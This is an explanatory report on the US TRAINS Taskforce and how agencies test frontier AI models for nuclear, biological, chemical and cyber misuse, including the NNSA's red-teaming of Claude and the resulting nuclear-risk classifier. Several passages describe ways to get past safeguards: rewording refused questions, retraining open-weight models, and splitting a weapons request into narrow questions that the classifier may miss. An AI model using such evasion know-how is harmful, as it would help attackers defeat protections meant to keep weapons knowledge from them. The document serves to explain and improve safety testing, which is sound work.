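# The TRAINS Taskforce: how US agencies jointly test AI models for national-security risks

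## What the taskforce is and how a national-security test of an AI model works

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is a group of US government agencies that jointly test whether advanced AI models could help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or damage critical infrastructure. The US AI Safety Institute, an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the group on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the other founding members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. The members jointly develop test methods, assess risks and run exercises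 in which experts play the attacker.

No single agency could do this work alone. The institute has people who know how to test machine-learning models, and it is the office that AI companies deal with, a role NIST (2025) confirmed when the Commerce Department reorganized the institute. But checking a model's advice on a nuclear device requires knowing the right answer, and the Energy Department and its laboratories keep that knowledge among staff with security clearances and on computers cut off from the public internet. The NSA has comparable knowledge about breaking into networks. However, a weapons designer or an NSA analyst may have little experience in getting a language model to perform at its best, which strongly affects the test result.

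### One office, three names

The office that chairs the taskforce has changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn.

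The order changed vocabulary and left the law alone. Existing rules on AI stand unless Congress amends them, and the new term marks no technical milestone, as Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. An "SI system" in a CAISSI document is what CAISI used to call an AI system. One of the taskforce's founding members has a new name too. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon turned its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office into the Super Intelligence Office, and its existing programs carry on, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

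### From agreement to report

The taskforce has no publicly available test protocol. The closest substitute is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which chairs the taskforce. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, and "dual-use" means that the same ability can serve good and bad ends. The institute wrote the guidelines mainly for developers, so they describe how a careful test should go, and a real taskforce exercise may well differ. They cover deliberate misuse, not accidents, and have long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, but none on nuclear weapons.

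Testing a model before release begins with an agreement with its developer, because the government has no copy of the model. These agreements are voluntary, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 kept them voluntary. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Testers don't need an agreement if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. CAISI evaluated one such open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and NIST credits that work to CAISI, not to the taskforce.

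Most people use a model through a company's app or programming interface, with safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from being used for harm, such as training it to decline dangerous requests, running a separate program that scans conversations and blocks some of them, or limiting who gets an account. Developers sometimes give testers a version with fewer safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. It also suggests that testers work out the least access an attacker would need, which could be an ordinary account or possession of the weights, the numbers that define the model.

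Testers also need a threat scenario, which the institute calls a threat profile, specifying who the attacker is, what harmful tasks the attacker wants to complete, how the model would help, and how harm would follow. The rest of the test depends on this profile. A criminal gang and a foreign state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently, so the institute treats them as separate profiles. Clear advice on basic laboratory technique could matter a lot to a lone actor with little training but hardly at all to a state with its own scientists. The security agencies are hard to replace for this step because they know which attackers exist and what those attackers have tried.

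The testers derive tasks from the scenario, and the institute advises them to start with tasks that take few resources. Question sets take the fewest. They are lists of fixed questions that a computer can often mark against an answer key. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a benchmark, or standardized test, with 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, made with CAISSI. Agent tasks are closer to real use. The model gets a computer with ordinary tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice server, and its score depends on whether it gets in. Longer written answers, such as instructions for a laboratory procedure, need an expert with a marking scheme. Another AI system can do the marking instead, with some additional error.

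The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells testers to adjust the prompts, add software tools and retrain the model where that raises its performance, because a low score after a halfhearted attempt is poor evidence of what a determined attacker would achieve. When testers interpret the score, they should allow for any further effort an attacker could make.

A test score is stronger evidence when the task is closer to the real misuse. Testers cannot responsibly have a model help make an actual bioweapon, so they use stand-ins: a harmless agent with similar properties, a single difficult step from a long procedure, or a task that experts are confident is much easier than the dangerous one. Failure on an easier task is reassuring, because a model that cannot find security flaws in short snippets of code, for example, is unlikely to find them in real software. Success shows only that the testers need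 a harder and more expensive test. Testing methods are still new, and in early 2026 NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

Expert red-teaming tests what prepared questions don't cover. A red team acts as the adversary and looks for any attack that works. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants the team to be independent of the developer, to have a clear goal and a measure of success, and to know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If the team has less time or money than the attacker, the institute suggests making its job easier, for instance by granting deeper access or splitting a complex task into parts.

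Even after a high score or a successful red team, testers need a baseline to establish that the model adds danger. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with the other resources at hand. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 25 of another 100 complete it with a search engine and textbooks. The uplift is 5 percentage points, so the 30 percent success rate alone would greatly overstate what the model contributed. The choice of baseline can determine the result. FedScoop describes uplift as help beyond what the user already knows, which is easy for a model to provide. The guidelines use a stricter baseline that also includes the tools an attacker could use instead.

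The most direct measurement is an uplift study, in which people carry out the task with an AI assistant. The institute sees no other way to get a directly meaningful result for tasks where the person's share of the work can't be cleanly separated from the model's. Such studies are slow, though, and 30 days of early access is probably too short for a serious one in a laboratory. They also don't test a whole attack, which usually takes materials, equipment and a means of delivery. The institute concedes that controls on dangerous materials may do more to determine the risk than the model does. The method is still unsettled. CAISSI published a first draft of guidance on it on 24 November 2026, two years after the taskforce began, and is taking comments until February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

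After the test, the testers report to the developer, which can strengthen a safeguard or delay the release, and to the agencies that would have to deal with the threat. Under the guidelines, the developer decides whether to release the model. The institute suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk the model may pose in the real world, because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model and get around its safeguards after it is released.

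### Capability and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is for an attacker to access that capability when safeguards are in place. The two are easy to confuse because both can consist of someone typing dangerous questions into a chat window.

A model that refuses every question about nerve agents would score close to zero on a question set, even if it knows the chemistry. Rewording a question might bring out the whole answer, which is why the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls safeguards "often brittle". Capability testers therefore want a version of the model that does not refuse, while safeguard testers want the version that the public will get and a red team with the skill and motive to break its safeguards.

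The results also inform different decisions. A dangerous capability behind strong safeguards may be tolerable in a product that the company can monitor and withdraw. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model, and nobody can recall the copies, so the capability result is nearly the only one that matters. The same is true if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, which is one reason for a government to care what a model can do even when its public version behaves well.

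### What classification changes

The government restricts classified information to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. In a test of weapons knowledge, the questions can be classified because a good list of questions about weapon design reveals which problems a designer has to solve. The answer key gives the solutions, and a correct answer from the model can be as sensitive as the key. The people who write, ask and mark classified questions need clearances, which most AI developers' employees and most academic testers do not have.

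Classification also determines where the model runs. Queries normally go to the developer's servers, but classified questions can't be sent there. Either the developer lets the government run the model on a secure network, which means trusting someone else with its most valuable property, or the agencies write unclassified stand-in questions and accept some loss of precision. CAISI, the office that talks to the companies, leads what NIST calls "unclassified evaluations". It coordinates with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and depends on them for classified work.

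After a test, a developer may learn that its model has a problem without seeing the question that exposed it, and the public may learn only that a test took place. This conflicts with the U.S. AI Safety Institute's own advice to document each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Outsiders cannot check a classified result or easily tell whether the test was thorough. Secrecy does have one technical benefit. Models learn published tests and then score higher on them than they should, and Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that a trustworthy test needs questions that no model has seen. Classified questions should meet that condition better than most. Secrecy also explains some of the gaps in the taskforce's public record, but not all of them, since NIST could name the agencies that have joined since 2024 without revealing any questions.

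### Timeline

- **24 October 2024:** President Biden issues the national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25), which assigns the testing duties.
- **20 November 2024:** AISI announces the TRAINS Taskforce.
- **January 2025:** AISI publishes the second draft of its misuse guidelines, AI 800-1.
- **3 June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Lutnick announces that AISI will become CAISI.
- **4 May 2026:** NIST updates its taskforce announcement and puts participation at more than ten agencies.
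- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which gives the NSA the leading part in classified cyber testing.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump replaces NSM-25 with a new memorandum, NSPM-11.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump orders agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence".
- **October 2026:** The White House launches the Super Intelligence Force with six AI developers, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.
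- **By 28 October 2026:** CAISI takes the name CAISSI.
- **13 November 2026:** The Pentagon renames its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office.
- **24 November 2026:** CAISSI opens its draft guidance on measuring uplift for comment.
- **4 December 2026:** Trump defends the new term while some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

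## The October 2024 memorandum and the November 2024 launch

President Biden divided the government's AI testing among its agencies on 24 October 2024, four weeks before the taskforce launched. He did so in section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Most of the memorandum is about how military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, but section 3.3 covers the risks of misuse and accidents from models that private companies build.

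*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that NSM-25 mostly ignores the AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition, and concentrates on frontier models. This limited the testing, because Biden defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge. A specialized program that designs proteins, for example, falls outside the AI Safety Institute's duty to test models before release, however dangerous it may be. The classified chemical and biological work could still include such a program, since it was to cover "advanced AI models" in general.

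### Who had to test what, and by when

The institute became the main point of contact for AI developers and had to build a lasting capacity to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release. These tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models that act on their own, and other risks as they came up. The Energy Department was to lead testing for nuclear risk, even when it was unclassified. Within 180 days, the institute was to "pursue" tests of at least two unreleased models, if companies cooperated.

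Biden assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA, which had 120 days to develop rapid, systematic tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The NSA had to do this work through its AI Security Center and coordinate it with the institute.

The Energy Department, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had the same 120 days to prepare to test models for nuclear and radiological risks. Its order was softer, requiring it only to "seek to develop" the capability, but far more detailed. The department was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, write automated tests and keep them up to date, and give human red teams a way to work with the models. It also had to arrange the technical and legal means of moving a company's model into those facilities quickly and securely. By day 180 it was to complete its first evaluations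 of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving the model. Testers were to evaluate the model without major changes and, where appropriate, after retraining or other changes that could improve its performance.

Responsibility for classified chemical and biological testing was more divided. Under the memorandum, the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department and the institute had 210 days to jointly write a roadmap, in consultation with the Defense Department. Homeland Security would also supply threat information and help interpret results, while the Energy Department would set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) simplifies this arrangement, describing Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats in coordination with other agencies.

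The NSA had four months to get ready to test, while the agencies working on chemical and biological threats had seven months to produce a roadmap. One likely reason for the difference is that the roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright, and a secret government program that measures how well a model helps to make them could look like a breach.

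| Agency | Domain and task | Classified? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks: test at least two models before release | No | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| NSA | Offensive cyber: develop rapid testing | Yes | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Energy Department, mainly NNSA | Nuclear and radiological: develop rapid testing | Both | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
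| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological: complete first evaluations of a frontier model | Depends on the model and test | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Chemical and biological: write a roadmap for testing | Yes (the planned tests) | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
| Energy Department | Chemical and biological: set up a pilot project with test facilities | Yes | 270 days (21 July 2025) |

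The memorandum also required any agency that tested an AI system for safety to share its results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. The institute and the Energy Department each had to report to the President at least once a year on what they had found and whether their test methods were good enough. Biden did not require either to publish these reports.

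Agencies remained free to test models they were considering buying, and the institute had no role in judging whether a model suited the government's own national-security work. A Pentagon trial of a chatbot for its own staff therefore falls outside the testing that section 3.3 assigned to the institute, even though the Pentagon belongs to the taskforce.

NSM-25 created a different interagency body, the AI National Security Coordination Group. Biden ordered the chief AI officers of eleven departments and agencies to form it within 45 days, with co-chairs from the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The group covered the government's own use of AI in national security systems.

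The memorandum's unclassified text does not mention the TRAINS Taskforce. Its classified annex mainly addresses threats from adversaries, according to an official in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing* (2024). The taskforce seems to have been the institute's own way of meeting a looser obligation to work with other agencies. Five days after the memorandum, Laurie Locascio (2024), then NIST's director, listed what the institute now had to do in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*. It had to coordinate with other agencies on classified testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and with the NSA and the Energy Department on test planning. Neither of these items had a deadline, unlike most of the others on her list.

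### The launch on 20 November 2024

The institute announced the taskforce 27 days after the memorandum, on the first day of a San Francisco meeting of AI safety institutes from around the world. NIST presented the taskforce as a way to put the memorandum's "whole-of-government approach" into practice.

The institute chaired the taskforce. The Defense Department's members were the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Homeland Security joined with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) joined from the health department. The Energy Department joined with ten of its national laboratories, listed in its copy of the NIST announcement: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.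 Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia are the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

This list matches section 3.3 fairly closely. Every department with a testing duty joined, as did NIH and CISA, which had none. Biden had not mentioned NIH, and CISA's role in the section was to apply the institute's guidance and help publish advice on security flaws in AI. NIST did not name the NNSA, although that agency had the main nuclear role and oversees the weapons laboratories. The NSA is the only intelligence agency on the list. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had other work under NSM-25, but NIST did not include them among the initial members.

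The taskforce's formal remit is broader than the testing duties it is based on. NIST's list covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities", and it allows for others. The nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber domains come from section 3.3 of the memorandum, and critical infrastructure is CISA's main responsibility.

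Conventional military capabilities are harder to account for, because the unclassified memorandum does not assign any agency to test for them and NIST did not define the term in its announcement. Such testing would presumably check whether a model could help an adversary design ordinary weapons, such as missiles and drones, or plan their use, and the Pentagon's two members would be the obvious people to do it. But this work may never have begun. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described the institute's successor as assessing models for dangerous capabilities in the cyber, chemical and biological domains, and did not mention conventional military ones.

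NIST promised three kinds of work: new evaluation methods and benchmarks, joint risk assessments, and joint red-teaming exercises. It gave no dates or number of tests, did not promise to publish anything, and did not specify that testing would take place before a model's release. A month later, taskforce member Jessica Baweja, a psychologist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, told PNNL (2024) that the taskforce would let AI safety experts evaluate models "before they are deployed" and find out whether people could use them for harm. Her colleague Nathan Hodas expected the results to show which safeguards a model might need.

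NIST also did not explain where the taskforce would get its models. It did not mention AI companies' agreements with the government or say that access was voluntary. The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release, so the taskforce could probably rely on those.

The most important omission from the announcement is classified testing, which Biden assigned to individual agencies in the memorandum. The NSA could therefore have built and run a classified cyber test in 2025 on the President's orders, whether or not the taskforce ever met. Such a test would show that the NSA was doing its job under NSM-25, but it would count as the taskforce's work only if other members helped to design it, run it or judge the results.

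### No public charter

A senior official on the White House press call described NSM-25 as "a formal charter" for the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce itself doesn't appear to have a public charter, budget, staff list or voting rule. PNNL named Baweja and Hodas as its two representatives, but it is only one of the ten laboratories.

The closest thing to a charter is a single slide in NIST's March 2026 presentation, which gives the taskforce three goals: to make the collaboration led by the institute's successor work in practice, to use the agencies' expertise in evaluations, and to pass the findings to national-security agencies for their own use. The last goal was not in NIST's 2024 announcement. Agencies could use a weakness that testers find in a model to defend networks, and conceivably to attack them.

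The same slide lists only the founding agencies as current members. Five weeks later, NIST said more than ten agencies were participating. Without a membership list, there is no way to tell whether several agencies joined in April 2026 or NIST was counting offices and occasional participants that it had left off the slide.

NIST does publish a charter for another interagency group, which coordinates agencies' work on technical standards. The *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter* sets out whom the group reports to, who picks its co-chairs and who can dissolve it. The group must meet at least three times a year, and the charter lapses after three years unless a parent committee renews it. A similar charter for the taskforce would not reveal anything about weapons.

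It would, however, settle some practical questions, such as who chooses the models to test, whether a laboratory can refuse a request because it has more urgent work, and who decides when the institute and the NSA disagree about whether a result is alarming enough to raise with the developer. Biden left each agency's legal authority as it was, so the chair has no evident power to overrule the others, and members presumably settle such matters by negotiation. They probably negotiate funding too, since NIST expected each member to lend its own experts, equipment and resources.

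### Why a taskforce and not a new agency

The alternatives were to create one agency for all the testing or to let each agency run its own program. People often debated designs like these in 2023 and 2024, usually as ways to regulate AI rather than to test it for national-security risks, but many of their arguments also apply to testing.

A single agency would keep its experts and experience in one place, as the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argued in *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023). A taskforce can lose what it has learned when a member agency reassigns two people. An agency created by Congress would also have its own powers, and a president could not dissolve it as if it were a working group.

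Some senators' April 2024 plan, archived as ETO AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, would have required developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model. It left open whether an interagency body, an existing agency or a new one should grant the licenses. By December the senators had chosen an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department to guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. A Senate-confirmed under secretary would have led the office, FedScoop reported, and it would have issued a "take-home test" that developers could use to evaluate their own systems. Mitt Romney introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of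 2024* (2024) on 19 December, a month after the taskforce's launch. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

But a new office would still have had to coordinate with the Energy Department and the NSA, because it would have depended on their experts and secrets unless Congress had moved those as well. It would have had more authority when it asked for their help.

Separate agency programs would each be run by people who know the threat, and the NSA would not have to explain its methods to a standards agency. But a frontier model is one product with many abilities, so several agencies would have to negotiate access with the same few companies, and each would have to learn for itself how to get the model to perform at its best. Some threats also involve more than one agency's expertise. Testing whether a model could help someone take over a chemical plant's control system,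 for example, would require people who understand network intrusion, industrial equipment and toxic chemicals.

There is also a legal argument for a civilian chair. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for licensing of frontier developers, advises against moving the institute into the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. It warns that rules on "US persons", which limit what intelligence agencies may do with information about Americans and American companies, would make it hard for the institute to deal with developers after such a move. A company may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to NIST than to a spy agency. The arrangement in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) fits this reasoning, since the institute deals with industry and "streamlined mechanisms" connect it with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies.

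The think tank SCSP warned in its *AI Regulatory Options Memo* (2023) that other agencies might not see a new office inside an existing department as a neutral facilitator. It also warned of rubber-stamping when one office reviews a case first and then hands it to a specialist agency. Both problems could affect the taskforce. The NSA might see the institute as a rival for access to the companies, or the institute might pass on whatever the NSA concluded because it could not see the underlying evidence.

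Still, a taskforce was probably the best choice available in late 2024. The institute could set it up in under four weeks without a new law, and Congress had not created anything better. The realistic alternative was separate programs with an instruction to share results.

### Doubts at the time

The institute was small for the work Biden gave it. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted eight deliverables it had to produce, alone or with others, within a year. He wrote in the CSET commentary that the institute lacked significant funding or staff, and that its activities had so far consisted of guidance and best practices. He also found the division of labor between the institute and the "expert agencies" unclear, and thought that sorting it out would take bureaucratic skill as well as technical talent. The taskforce partly addressed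 the staff shortage by letting the institute borrow experts it could not hire, though someone at the institute still had to organize them.

NSM-25 provided no new funding. Agencies had to carry it out with whatever Congress appropriated, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, asked Congress to fund its requirements in a speech on the day of its release. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* quotes him as saying he had received "strong bipartisan signals of support".

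The other obvious weakness was that companies chose whether to provide their models, both for the classified tests and for the institute's own. The Energy Department's 30-day limit for its first nuclear evaluations began only once the NNSA had the model, so it would never begin if no company provided one. On the press call, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' commitments binding, so that they would not depend on "the whims of these CEOs". An official answered that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum focused on the government's own commitments. Four days after the memorandum's release, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) welcomed the larger role for the AI Safety Institute but urged the government to move to compulsory requirements.

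Partial cooperation was a more likely problem in 2024 than outright refusal, at least among the leading American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed up for testing, and FedScoop reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, praised the memorandum and highlighted the institute's role. But a company could subtly weaken the tests by giving testers only a few days with a model or by withholding the version without safeguards. Section 3.3 set no minimum for testing time or access.

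Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the launch and intended to repeal the executive order under which Biden had created the institute. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported both the launch and doubt about the institute's future, and MeriTalk reported that members of Congress were hurrying to give the institute a basis in law. The taskforce was even more vulnerable, because it depended on the institute for its chair and on other agencies for nearly everything else. Every testing deadline Biden had set fell after he left office on 20 January 2025, the earliest by a month, so Trump's appointees would decide whether to enforce them. NSM-25 remained in force until Trump replaced it in June 2026.

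## Nuclear and radiological testing by the Energy Department and its laboratories

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons secret by law, along with information about producing the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them. This information, legally termed Restricted Data, is classified from the moment someone writes it down or works it out, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call it "born secret", whereas most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them.

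It is hard for an AI company to test a model rigorously for nuclear weapons knowledge on its own. A precise question about warhead design might contain Restricted Data, and an engineer without a clearance cannot lawfully get the answers needed to grade the model's responses.

The law still lets companies test a model with textbook physics, and their employees can get security clearances. Some OpenAI researchers, for example, have clearances and advise the national laboratories on AI safety. It is also unclear how far the law restricts people without access to secrets who work from public sources. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which a writer had pieced together from unclassified material. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar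 information, and no higher court ruled on the question.

In NSM-25, Biden also gave the Energy Department the unclassified nuclear tests, which the Atomic Energy Act did not require, so secrecy law only partly explains why the department leads. The other reason is its expertise. A company can write a hundred questions about nuclear physics from public sources, but its staff probably can't tell which ones matter to someone building a bomb, or whether a fluent answer contains an error that would make the device fail.

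### What the laboratories contribute

The Energy Department's NNSA leads this testing for the whole government, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The department promised to supply facilities, infrastructure and expertise, including knowledge of how weapons work and how states and terrorists might try to get them. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who spoke publicly about testing Claude, was in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, not weapons design.

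Scientists at the weapons laboratories can also check a model's output against design calculations and the records of past nuclear tests. This lets them determine whether the output is correct, while an outside physicist could only judge whether it is plausible.

NIST did not say what each of the taskforce's ten laboratories would do, but they could contribute very different expertise. Only Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are weapons laboratories. Idaho specializes in reactors and Savannah River in nuclear materials, while Oak Ridge produces isotopes and runs some of the world's fastest computers. Argonne, Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest have long worked on nuclear science and nonproliferation, among other fields. Lawrence Berkeley does unclassified research, so its scientists are more likely to help with test methods than with weapons questions.

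Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is the only laboratory whose own account gives some idea of its role. PNNL presented its contribution as expertise in AI and in how people use it, rather than in nuclear weapons. Both of its representatives came from its AI programs. Baweja leads work on AI literacy, or how well staff understand and use AI, and Hodas leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Hodas said that organizations often adopt new technology before anyone has had time to learn its limits, and he wanted the taskforce to explore the strengths and weaknesses of new models. Such expertise is useful in any of the taskforce's domains, so a laboratory's membership is weak evidence that it tests models for nuclear risk.

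### A year of red-teaming Claude

The best-documented nuclear test of a frontier model began in April 2024, when the NNSA started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the work public that November. The testers examined whether people could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, and the pilot was to run until February 2025.

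Anthropic and the NNSA ran Claude in a top secret environment, so the NNSA's staff could question it without sending their prompts over the public internet. Anthropic believed that no one had used a frontier model in such an environment before. Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company.

In its account of the project, Anthropic did not say whether the testers could include real weapons data in their prompts. Top Secret is a level of classification, whereas Restricted Data is a category with its own access rules, so a system approved for Top Secret information may not be approved for Restricted Data. If the testers couldn't enter real data, they would have had to use stand-in questions.

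Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that those groups could run their own tests. The public therefore doesn't know how many people tested Claude, what tasks they set, whether they used a version without safeguards, or whether they compared its help with what a search engine or a textbook offers. Above all, the public doesn't know whether either model gave answers that would have helped a weapons program. Both models are now old, and we would learn little about the models of 2026 from even a full report.

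### From classified testing to an unclassified tool

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that had come out of the red-teaming. The program sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones, much as an email filter separates out spam. Anthropic built it with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The company also described how they did this even though the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations.

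After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the indicators with Anthropic's team. Anthropic's staff could then apply indicators based on cleared experts' knowledge without learning the underlying secrets.

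Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. They ran these through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA experts, who checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the process. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that using artificial prompts protected users' privacy (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*).

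This is a clever arrangement, but the NNSA may have had to leave the most telling signs off the indicator list because they would reveal what a weapons designer needs to know. If so, the classifier would be better at catching people who ask crude or obvious questions than a skilled team that knows enough to ask about one narrow problem at a time. The published test could not reveal this weakness, because its prompts came from the same unclassified material as the classifier.

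The classifier is a safeguard, and its success is weak evidence of what Claude can do. The NNSA could have written a good list of suspicious questions even if Claude had answered them all badly.

### How good the classifier is

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. The remaining 5.2 percent of harmful prompts passed as benign. (It is easy to mix up the two kinds of error, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) carries a correction for having done so.)

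Anthropic did not state what share of the prompts were harmful, but it can be calculated from these figures. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8 percent of the whole set, so harmful prompts made up about 73 percent of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2). FedScoop put the number of prompts at more than 300. With exactly 300, there would have been about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only 81 harmless ones.

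Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless conversations would still classify all 81 correctly about 44 percent of the time. Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 such conversations are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of them but would also flag 999 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in ten flags would be correct.

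Anthropic took the absence of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But in real use, when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it summarizes many flagged conversations together. In practice, the classifier selects conversations for a later, final judgment.

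The classifier also worked outside the prepared test, flagging deliberately worrying prompts that some of Anthropic's own red-teamers sent to Claude without knowing that the classifier was on. This is better evidence than the artificial prompts in one respect, because the red-teamers were not trying to fit the NNSA's list. But Anthropic did not report how many of their prompts the classifier caught or missed, or its error rates on ordinary traffic. The company was monitoring only a percentage of Claude conversations at the time and called the classifier an "experimental addition" to its safeguards.

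The published score may also be too high. Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds of testing and did not say whether it had reserved fresh prompts for the final round. A classifier adjusted until it does well on one set of prompts is likely to do somewhat worse on new ones.

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Neither Anthropic nor FedScoop named a company that had done so.

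### Not a taskforce project

Nobody involved has publicly credited the taskforce with this work. Anthropic described the red-teaming and the classifier as a partnership with the NNSA and the laboratories, without mentioning the taskforce. In a later announcement about working with the Energy Department, it again named the NNSA as its partner on the classifier. Axios and FedScoop gave the same account.

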